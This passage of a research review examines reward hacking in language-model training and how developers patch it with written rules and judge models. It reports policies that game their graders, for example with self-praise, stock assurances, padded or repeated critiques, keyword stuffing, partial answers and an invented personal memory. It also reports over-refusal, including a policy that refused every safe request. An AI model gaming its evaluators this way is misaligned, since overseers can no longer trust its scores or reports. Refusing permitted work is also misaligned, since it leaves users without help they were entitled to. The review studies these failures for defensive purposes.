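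They came closer to isolating the effect of the principles in a separate experiment, by training the same base model, LLaMA-2-70B, with three different lists of principles. The table gives each resulting model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

| Principles used in training | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 91% | 90% | 77% | 88% |
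| Helpfulness | 88% | 92% | 77% | 77% |
| Harmlessness | 93% | 86% | 79% | 77% |
| Honesty | 91% | 92% | 80% | 88% |

Each list improved the quality it described by 2 or 3 points. The harmlessness list lowered helpfulness by 4 points, and two of the lists lowered scores in the "other" category by 11 points. These side effects were larger than the intended gains, though the tests used whole lists rather than single patches, and the runs lasted only 20 to 50 steps.

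The evidence for deleting principles is weaker. The researchers removed the safety principles and trained a cautious chat model for 100 steps. They present this as a way to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests, but they report only that its MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, and MT-Bench does not measure refusals.

One of their examples shows a different risk, that the scorer may pick a response that satisfies the principles but not the request. They generated 64 responses to a request for a review of a symphony concert and had the scorer pick the best under different principles. It picked a review under helpfulness principles, but under honesty principles it picked a seven-step plan that began with attending the concert and taking notes. The plan invents nothing, so it arguably satisfies the honesty principles better than any review could, but it is useless to someone who wants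 a review. It is also an instance of the first of the three exploits, giving general advice instead of doing the task. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so this one doesn't show how often this happens, only that it can happen when the scorer chooses among as few as 64 responses.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that writing principles is difficult, because nobody can foresee every situation that arises in training and conflicts between principles can have unexpected results. They also report that Dromedary-2 still sometimes invented facts and made reasoning errors, which they attribute partly to the limits of the scorer. The list always included a principle requiring accuracy, but the scorer often had no way to check whether a response met it.

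### Principles the scorer has never seen

Any new patch is a principle that was absent from the scorer's training, so patching depends on how well scorers follow such principles. *RewardAnything* points out that SALMON's developers released neither the scorer nor its training data, and that nobody had systematically studied how such a scorer handles new principles. The paper introduced its own test, RABench, to fill that gap.

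The developers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 to train their scorer and keeping the other 50 for the test. For each test prompt, ten language models wrote responses meant to follow a given principle. Four strong models scored and ranked the responses by that principle, and an algorithm kept the longest ordering that at least three of the four supported. Two people checked each ordering, and the developers discarded any that either person rejected. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

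| Scorer | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Best of three preference reward models | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything was built from | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter scorer can therefore follow unseen principles about as well as a much larger general model. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the four judges that produced the reference rankings, which may have inflated their scores. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a judge and scored only 72.8%.

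The last row of the table, which matters most for patching, shows that a scorer that isn't given the principle still ranks two thirds of the pairs correctly. This is probably because all ten models tried to follow the principle, and the stronger ones both followed it better and wrote better responses, so general quality predicts much of the ranking. The principles account for about 14 points of RewardAnything's accuracy. Comparing that accuracy with the 50% expected by chance would greatly overstate how much RewardAnything relies on them.

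Accuracy depended heavily on the training method. When the developers trained the same model to imitate correct evaluations, without reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 62.3%, lower than the untrained model's. They compare this version to SALMON, but it is weak evidence about SALMON, whose scorer produced a single number and learned from pairs. Preventing RewardAnything from writing out its reasoning before scoring reduced its accuracy to 73.9%. Working through an unfamiliar rule before applying it seems to help a scorer, but it also means that scoring takes more compute during training.

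The responses in RABench come from models that were trying to follow the principle, with varying success. In patching, the reward model must also score responses produced by reward hacking, which may only appear to follow the principle. An accuracy of 82% on RABench is therefore weak evidence of how the reward model would score them.

### How the wording changes the result

*RewardAnything* also includes an experiment that more closely resembles an exploit. It uses the hard section of RM-Bench, an existing test for reward models, where the wrong answer is long and well formatted and the right answer is short, so a scorer that favours length and formatting will fail. Skywork, a preference reward model, scored 89.3% on the easy section and 52.6% on the hard one. RewardAnything-8B scored 84.4% on the hard section with a principle that put factual correctness ahead of style and length. Qwen3-8B,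 before its training as a scorer, scored 74.4% with the same principle.

The developers then varied the principle. Accuracy on the hard section was 82.5% when the principle told the scorer to focus only on correctness, and 81.6% when it allowed length to count only between equally correct responses. Accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. A developer who adds a rule against padding should therefore state what happens when it conflicts with other rules, rather than leave the scorer to balance them.

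The developers also compared principles at three levels of clarity. The vaguest was "Good responses are preferred". The second favored accurate and detailed responses. The third ranked the objectives, explicitly placing a correct, concise response above an incorrect, detailed one. The third worked best, and the second could do worse than the vague one. The developers conclude that listing objectives without ranking them confuses the scorer. A simpler explanation is that the second principle favors detail in a test where the more detailed response is always wrong, so the scorer may have been following it correctly.

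The third principle resembles a patch, because its last clause describes the trap in the test almost exactly. Its success is encouraging for developers who already know the exploit. But the three versions differ in meaning as well as clarity, so the experiment does not measure sensitivity to wording alone. Measuring that would require writing the same rule in several ways and checking whether the scores stayed the same. A patch would be hard to trust if it worked in one phrasing but failed in another with the same meaning.

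*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* compared narrow and broad principles before these scorers existed. It found that principles aimed at particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, effectively suppressed those traits. It then tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and found that the largest models generalised from it to avoid many of the same traits. More detailed principles still gave finer control over specific harms. The principles were used only to train a preference model, so the experiment did not test how a scorer responds to a sentence added later.

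A developer facing the self-praise exploit might write a broad rule against any text meant to influence the grader. This would cover flattery, claims of expertise and reassurances about accuracy as well as boasts. It would also require more interpretation, because the judge would have to infer the purpose of a sentence. SALMON's test covers only a narrow rule that names the behaviour, applied to a response that displays it openly.

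### Choosing principles by their effect

A sensible principle may still fail to improve the scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, compared scoring with no principles, with principles the scorer wrote itself, and with a filtered set. To make the filtered set, they had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times for each example, then kept the principles that led to the correct choice. They tested on Chat Hard, which contains difficult conversational pairs, and IFEval, which covers following precise instructions.

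| Scorer and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, its own | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, its own | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Principles that the models wrote for themselves made almost no difference, except that Gemma gained about 5 points on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped in all four cases, by nearly 9 points for Gemma on Chat Hard and by less than 2 points in the others.

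The filter used the correct answers to the same examples on which the researchers then measured accuracy, so these gains are probably overstated. A principle could pass the filter by luck or because it suited one pair. The principles were also specific to each prompt, whereas a patch usually applies to all of them. Still, a developer could use a similar method to check patches quickly, by collecting labelled pairs that contain the exploit, trying several wordings, keeping the one that ranks the pairs best, and then confirming it on pairs not used to choose it. Some of those pairs should have the exploit in the better response, and some should have no exploit. Otherwise the check has the same flaw as SALMON's, where penalising the praise was enough to get the right answer.

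Liu and colleagues then trained a scorer, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, to write principles for each prompt before scoring the responses, rewarding it when it identified the best one. Without its own principles, the trained model's average over four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Models thus appear able to learn to write useful principles, which GPT-4o did not reliably do without such training.

They also mention that scorers of this kind sometimes fail to apply principles that involve calculation or pattern matching, and suggest giving them tools such as a code interpreter. Some of the most natural patches are principles of this type. A rule that limits a response to 200 words, or forbids a phrase from appearing more than twice, is clear to a person, but a language model may miscount. A developer who can define an exploit that precisely can check for it exactly with ordinary code instead of a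 reward model.

### Why a good test result can fail in training

All these tests used responses that existed before the researchers added the principle. Training against the reward model favours whatever wordings it misses, so even a very high detection rate on a fixed set can fall sharply during training.

Suppose a policy gives plain answers half the time and boasts the other half. As in the earlier three-response example, a plain answer earns 1.0, a boast earns 1.6, and a patch subtracts 1 from every boast the judge detects. The judge detects 98% of the boasts in the developer's test set, far above the 60% needed to make boasting unprofitable on average, but it always misses the same wordings.

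Now suppose training reaches the best policy for a KL penalty of strength 0.1. By the earlier formula, training multiplies the ratio of missed boasts to plain answers by $e^{6}$, about 400, and the ratio of missed boasts to recognised boasts by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Missed boasts rise from 1% of the original responses to 89% of the output. With the patch, the policy boasts more often than before, and the judge recognises only about 0.2% of its boasts.

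Real training usually stops well short of this optimum. The outcome depends on how varied the policy's boasts are and how long training continues, neither of which can be measured from a fixed set of responses. A fixed set also can't contain an exploit that the policy adopts only after the patch makes the first one score poorly.

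## Developers' reports: rules added after a hack was seen in training

Some developers have described hacks that appeared in their own training runs and the rules they wrote in response. In these accounts, the policy kept training under the new rule, which a test on fixed responses cannot reproduce. But most of the papers mainly introduce a model or a method, so they usually cover the hack in a paragraph or two, with few numbers.

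### Self-praise in policies trained on rubrics

Two teams working with rubrics encountered self-praise, the exploit that Sun and colleagues had tested for SALMON. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. One language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and another used it to judge the responses. Early on, Maverick started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

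The team added two criteria to every rubric. One was that the response be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The other was that the response be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They write that this fully solved the problem.

They also trained a policy without the two criteria, a comparison that few such reports include. They describe the result only in words, saying that this policy tended to add artefacts or write overlong responses. Their one printed example is a teacher's request for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained without the criteria wrote that its jokes met the requirements, explained after each joke which requirements it met, and added a paragraph of assurances. It then revised one joke and printed the whole set again. The policy trained with the criteria wrote an introductory line and five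 jokes.

The jokes themselves did not follow the instructions any better. The teacher wanted about half of them to involve fruit or vegetables. Without the criteria, four of the five jokes did, and with the criteria, all five did. One example can't establish a pattern, but there was no reason to expect a rule against self-praise to improve the jokes.

He and colleagues had also trained the judge on rubric checks by human experts. Its agreement with people, measured by an F1 score between 0 and 1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728. A policy trained with the untrained judge was asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. It started counting its exclamation marks in the reply and rewrote the invitation several times. If that run included the two extra criteria, as the team's method normally does, the untrained judge failed to enforce them. The policy trained with the trained judge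 wrote a clean invitation, but it used ten exclamation marks, an error that a line of code would have caught.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, looked for hacks more systematically. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, using a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The team went through the responses with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring patterns, and wrote a rule against opening with praise for the user's question and against praising the response itself. They applied the rule in all later stages of training.

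They report that training became much more stable and could continue for longer because the rule reduced sudden jumps in reward. They give no figures for this and describe no run without the rule. The later stages also had different tasks and rubrics, which could have affected stability. A hack that spreads gradually may cause no sudden jump, and a search that starts from abnormally high rewards can miss a hack that slightly raises the reward of many responses.

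### Naming the behaviour or the intent

The criterion used by He and colleagues is loose. It gives verbose self-evaluation as an example of a "weird artifact" and leaves the judge to decide what else counts. Huang and colleagues' rule is close to a step-by-step procedure. The judge isolates the first sentence and checks whether it praises the user's question, with words such as "good" and "interesting" as clues. It then looks for three forms of self-praise: a phrase like "this response is" followed by a compliment, a note that compliments the response, and a compliment in bold.

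Detailed instructions probably make the judge more consistent, but they leave more gaps. For example, praise for the question doesn't count as opening praise if it comes in the second sentence. The kindergarten reply would also mostly pass if a judge applied the three patterns literally. Its closing paragraph begins "I've made sure that all the jokes explicitly mention numbers", which assures the judge that the reply meets a requirement without calling the reply good. He et al.'s looser wording could cover that sentence if the judge thinks it weird.

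The detailed rule can also flag good responses. If a student asks whether a question would suit an essay, "Yes, that is a good question" may be the right answer, but it fits the definition of opening praise. Broader bans on self-evaluation may also penalise honest caveats, as SALMON's patch may. If the other rules favour a single direct answer, the two together may train the policy to sound more certain than it should.

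### Vetoes and fitted weights

Both teams gave no reward to a response that broke a new rule. Huang and colleagues gave a flagged response a reward of zero, whatever its other merits. He and colleagues, who added two criteria, gave a reward of 1 only to responses that met every criterion, new and old, and 0 to all others.

With a veto, the developer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty would outweigh the hack. The judge still has to detect it often enough. Suppose that plain responses satisfy the original criteria 40% of the time, and that self-praise raises this to 60% by misleading the judge. If the judge detects self-praise at a rate $d$ and wrongly flags plain responses at a rate $f$, independently of its other verdicts, the veto makes self-praise unprofitable when

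$$0.6\,(1 - d) < 0.4\,(1 - f).$$

The judge has to catch more than a third of the self-praise if it never wrongly flags a plain response, and more than 40% if it wrongly flags 10% of them.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the fraction of criteria met. If the two new criteria are added to a rubric of eight, a boast lowers that reward by a tenth of its maximum. Winning false credit for one other criterion cancels that loss. The all-or-nothing policy scored 58.1% on the team's benchmark and the fractional one 53.6%, but the team did not measure whether hacking contributed to the difference.

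OpenAI had already found a way to set penalties without guessing or using a veto. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to change safety behaviour without collecting new human comparisons each time. In one of their experiments, annotators had favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a preference often means relabelling data.

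They wrote short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains judgmental language. A grader model estimated the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement was true, and the reward became

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is again the preference model's score. To choose the weights $w_i$, they generated better and worse responses to each prompt, using the rules to decide which were better, and minimised

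$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(\text{worse}) - R(\text{better})\big)\big].$$

The loss for a pair falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If the preference model gives the worse response a lead of 2, for example, the rules have to favour the better response by 3. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop and needs no new human labels. Writing a new statement takes more work, because the researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's prompts, and a new statement would presumably need some labels of its own. Accuracy on those 518 labels rose from 44% with the smallest grader model to 94% with the largest.

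Members of the team, who did not know which model had written which reply, then judged the trained policies.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness data and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the written rules produced slightly less safety than training with the human data, but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. Part of the gain came from a step before reinforcement learning, in which the policy imitated ideal responses that the researchers generated from the same rules. Imitation alone improved safety less than imitation followed by reinforcement learning with the rules.

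The human safety data had initially caused a worse problem. The first policy trained with it refused every safe request in the evaluation, and so had a perfect safety score. The comparisons had too few examples in which refusing a safe request was ranked low, and the team had to repair the data. Adding comparisons to fix one fault can therefore introduce another that is just as serious.

Mu and colleagues came closest to patching when they added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had produced a policy that refused too much. Unnecessary refusals fell by 10%, and safety improved. They measured this against a policy trained on the same reward model without the rules, a comparison missing from Huang and colleagues' report. The experiment shows that written rules can correct a known fault in an old reward model, but because the rules were in place from the start,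 it does not show how well they would work against a hack that emerges mid-run.

### A second hack after the first fix

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two successive hacks. The policy in training was itself a reward model. It read two responses, wrote a critique, and chose the one it judged better. It earned a reward for choosing correctly, and a bonus if its critique made the same points as one written by a person. GPT-5-mini compared the two critiques.

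The team first measured similarity by recall, the share of the person's points that the policy also made. The policy learned to list a huge number of criticisms, since extra ones cost nothing and some would match. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. The team switched to the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the share of the policy's own points that match the person's. A policy that makes 12 points to cover all 3 of the person's has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4. The final version of the reward gave the bonus only for scores above 0.5.

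When Wang and colleagues trained for longer, the policy started repeating identical criticisms. Its responses became extremely long, and the bonus rose while the reward for correct choices fell. They don't explain why repetition raised the bonus, but it would have if GPT-5-mini counted each copy as a match. For example, if the person made two points, and the policy made one of them along with three that did not match, its F1 score would be 0.33. If it repeated the matching point nine more times and every copy counted, precision would rise from 0.25 to 0.77 and the F1 score to 0.61, enough for the bonus.

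This time the developers used a written rule, telling GPT-5-mini to check first whether the policy had repeated the same arguments. "Arguments" is a better word here than "sentences" because a policy can easily reword a sentence. The account of the two hacks gives no figures on repetition after the change.

The policy went from making many different criticisms to repeating one, which looks like displacement. The example is imperfect because the first fix changed a formula instead of adding a rule. The second hack also appeared only in longer training, so the policy might eventually have started repeating itself even without the first fix.

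The written instruction also directly affected the reward for only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs of responses in the main training data, the ones that came with human critiques. For the other 78%, the reward was predicted by a separate learned model, which did not take the instruction as input. This model learned from the scores on the pairs with critiques, and the team kept updating it during the run. An edit to the prompt therefore affected most of the training data only after this model had learned from the new scores.

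### Missing controls and unpublished failures

When a hack disappears after a rule is added, another change made at the same time may be the cause. He and colleagues improved the judge as well as the rubric, and Huang and colleagues moved to new stages of training. The comparison run from He and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence than the other claims of success, even though it has no hack rates. The reports also don't include how many wordings each team tried before one worked, and a team whose rule failed has little reason to publish it. As a result, the published cases can show that a rule sometimes helps, but not how often rules succeed.

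Neither Huang and colleagues nor He and colleagues report a new hack after their patches, but they don't describe looking for one either. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a little worrying. Asked when it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences, while the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The researchers present this as an example of more human-like style. Under the rubric shown with it, language should be plain and restrained, yet the story contains the phrase "My body was a symphony of ache". Their rule against praise covers neither the invented memory nor the overwriting, so a team that checked only for praise would have missed both. Nothing suggests that the rule caused either problem.

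A rule against self-praise would not apply to a hack that praises no one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes such a hack in a system that used a judge's scores to improve prompts automatically, without training a policy. Because the judge gave great weight to certain keywords, the system made every rationale begin with a stock passage full of them.

In the same paper, the developers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset of code repositories. On the full set of 54, it agreed on 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the 39 not used for tuning. A developer who words a rule to fit a handful of hacked responses may see a similar drop when the policy produces new ones.

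A patch that seems complete in a small experiment may have gaps that only a much larger training run would expose. In the earlier example of a run with 76,800 responses, an exploit that the policy produces once in a million responses would probably never occur. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning at the AI company Reflection, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks. At the same rate, the exploit would occur about 100 times. Reflection also tested its finished model on a reward hacking benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan. Such a test can reveal hacks that the developers had not thought to write a rule against.

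## Audited training runs: how policies satisfy the wording and miss the intent

Self-praise is much easier to spot in a response than advice that was only half given but got full credit from the judge, because the latter looks like an ordinary answer. Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy the literal wording of a criterion but violate its meaning. They present the idea as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Measuring it requires a second opinion on the judge's verdicts, which Mahmoud and colleagues obtained for four training runs. Their results matter for patching because a patch adds another criterion for the same judge to apply.

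### How the audit worked

The four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from RubricHub, a public collection with rubrics written by language models. Two runs used medical prompts and two used science prompts. In each domain, one run used rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used rewards from a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The training settings were otherwise identical.

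The three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded responses from successive stages of training, using the same grading instructions as the training judge. The main measure was the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge started accepting it during the stretch of training being measured. The measure therefore excludes credit the policy already had.

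| Training judge | Domain | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of this false credit comes from ordinary judge error rather than from training. Suppose that medical responses meet a quarter of their criteria, about what the reference judges found before training. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%, so it would credit 28.5% in total. Of those credits, 36% would be false, close to the 39% at the start of the medical run. The same calculation for the strong judge gives 18%, in the middle of its observed range. In medicine, then, training added a great deal of false credit under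 the weak judge and little or none under the strong one. In science, the calculation gives about 44% for the weak judge and 17% for the strong one. Both are below the observed rates, perhaps because newly credited criteria are harder to judge than average.

Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

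Training with the weak judge still produced some real improvement. In the medical run, the reward computed from the reference judges' verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no reference judges, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write a response, and measured how much less probable that response became once they removed the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap was smallest at step 250, when the reference judges' reward peaked. But the gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric,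 so it can't detect flaws in the rubric itself.

### How much a stronger judge helps

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested more judges on a task with known answers. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters worked on school maths problems, and the judges assessed each solution without seeing the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start later accepted fewer additional wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

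With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the policy's accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%. Late in training, the larger judge still accepted about half of all wrong answers. One accepted answer was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The experiment did not establish whether a better judge also slows the hacking.

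These judges were tiny by current standards, and a maths answer is either right or wrong, so the figures don't carry over to rubrics. But the effect is in the same direction as in the audit. A developer whose patch isn't working should therefore consider replacing the judge before rewriting the rule again.

### How far to trust the reference judges

The exploitation rate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the three models used to calculate it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked them against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and about as many by scientists, on different rubrics and on responses from older models. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1.

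By this measure, the strong training judge was as close to the experts as the reference judges were, so when it credits a criterion that the reference judges reject, there is no particular reason to assume the reference judges are right. The 15–28% exploitation rates under the strong judge may include many cases where a human expert would have agreed with the training judge. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain this way, since the reference judges stayed the same throughout.

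Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound on the hacking that people would find, because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three reference judges reject it. This rule protects against one judge's random mistakes, but not against a bias that all three share. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), all three model judges were stricter than human experts about whether a response met a criterion, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. If the audit's reference judges were too strict in the same way, the true rates would be lower than reported.

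Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When one of four judges, each from a different developer, rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The judges were especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Models trained on a majority vote of five judges then refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that they could previously answer. Those judges were much smaller than the ones in the audit, so the overlap among frontier models may be different.

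In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with stronger judges that took no part in the training, partly by misleading them.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the falsely credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's reason for accepting it and the reference judges' reasons for rejecting it, and wrote one sentence about what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three types. The examples below are invented.

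In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion requires advice to stop a new tablet and phone the doctor the same day, a response that advises only stopping the tablet gets full credit.

In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response didn't say. For example, a criterion might require the response to say that antibiotics don't work against colds. The response recommends rest and fluids without mentioning antibiotics, and the judge reasons that this advice implies the point.

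In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted responses that mentioned a related topic but did not make the precise claim the criterion required. For example, if the criterion is that a rash usually appears two to three days after the fever, the judge accepts a response that says only that a rash may appear.

The strong judge made fewer errors, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The types describe the errors but don't explain why judges make them, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. The method is also biased, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to explain how the training judge "was fooled", which left no room for the answer that the reference judges had been too strict.

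All three types concern how a response relates to a criterion, whatever the subject, which may be why a policy can exploit them on prompts it has never seen. Yue and Vance found that when a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. But when a grader rewarded long answers, the model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A habit of covering half of what a criterion requires, or of mentioning a topic without committing to a claim, seems more like the habit of writing long answers.

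### What the errors suggest about wording a patch

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test patches, so the advice that follows is inference from their error types.

A rule that forbids praising the user's question or the response itself is a compound criterion. A judge might check the opening for praise of the question, find none, and pass a response that ends with a boast. Two separate rules would be safer, but splitting can go too far. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each criterion in a training rubric be the smallest meaningful unit, not the smallest possible one, because very small criteria can reward confident wrong answers. For example, if one criterion asks for the right drug and another for the right dose, a response that gives the right drug at a dangerous dose earns half the credit. A developer could have the judge check each part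 separately and have the training code give credit only when every part passes.

A general reminder to be strict probably won't help. The audit's grading instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, yet the most common error was still giving credit for partial satisfaction. The instructions also made an exception for examples, so a response did not have to cover every item after "such as" or "including". A patch that requires every item on a list should avoid those words.

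The obvious way to stop the judge from crediting content that a response doesn't state is to make it first quote the passage that meets the criterion. This works for requirements, and also for bans if the rule describes the exploit, such as boasting, rather than its absence, which the judge can't quote.

The phrasing of a ban may also matter because all three types are errors of leniency, in which the judge is too quick to say that a criterion describes the response. If the judge is just as lenient with bans, it will let boasts through under "The response avoids self-praise". Using "The response praises itself" with a negative weight should catch more boasts, at least at first, but will also penalise some clean responses.

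The rule can state exactly what it covers, to stop a judge from accepting a related topic. Mehta and colleagues write the correct answer into factual criteria so that the judge doesn't have to recall it. One of their criteria, which required a poem to avoid alliteration, failed because the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". They fixed it by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed initial consonants. They check each criterion by grading a response by hand and confirming that the judge agrees. They then edit the response so that the correct verdict flips, and confirm that the judge's verdict flips too. For a patch, this would mean testing a response that contains a boast, the same response without it, and the same response with an honest caveat in its place.

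Checking a patch requires human verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model rewrites the rubric clauses that a panel of judges disagreed on, using the judges' explanations. The rewritten rubrics increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people. A developer who rewords a patch until several judges agree on it may therefore only have led them to make the same mistakes.

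### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical run with the strong judge to look for omissions in the rubric itself. The reference judges compared the trained policy's responses with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

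Without the rubric, they also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges without a rubric were not entirely neutral. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the starting model, whose responses were about a third as long.

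*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with different models and judges, including one test that doesn't depend on such instructions. Training on medical rubrics raised the policy's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians wrote and that weren't used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The reversal did not appear in creative and other writing tasks, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

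A stronger training judge also reduced this fault. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in medicine, overall quality dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 and 0.31. Poor judging may therefore explain part of what looks like a gap in the rubric, but not all of it.

Their proposed cause is the imbalance described earlier, in which about nine tenths of the rubric weight rewards including something and little of it penalises faults. The policy's results fit this explanation. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, while its success on the criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, 35 points, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer. Specific factual statements, which require knowledge, gained only 12.5 points.

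Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that those meeting more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise. The policy was apparently just making more claims, so a rule against false statements would have addressed only part of the problem and not the added length.

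They describe this evidence as correlational and propose controlled changes to the rubrics as the next step. They also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. But the general pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, reports that an independent measure of quality fell 22 points from its peak during rubric training.

### Testing the proposed cause

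Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which the true quality of a response can be calculated exactly. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role. The policy has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it, and an exact calculation shows which ones did.

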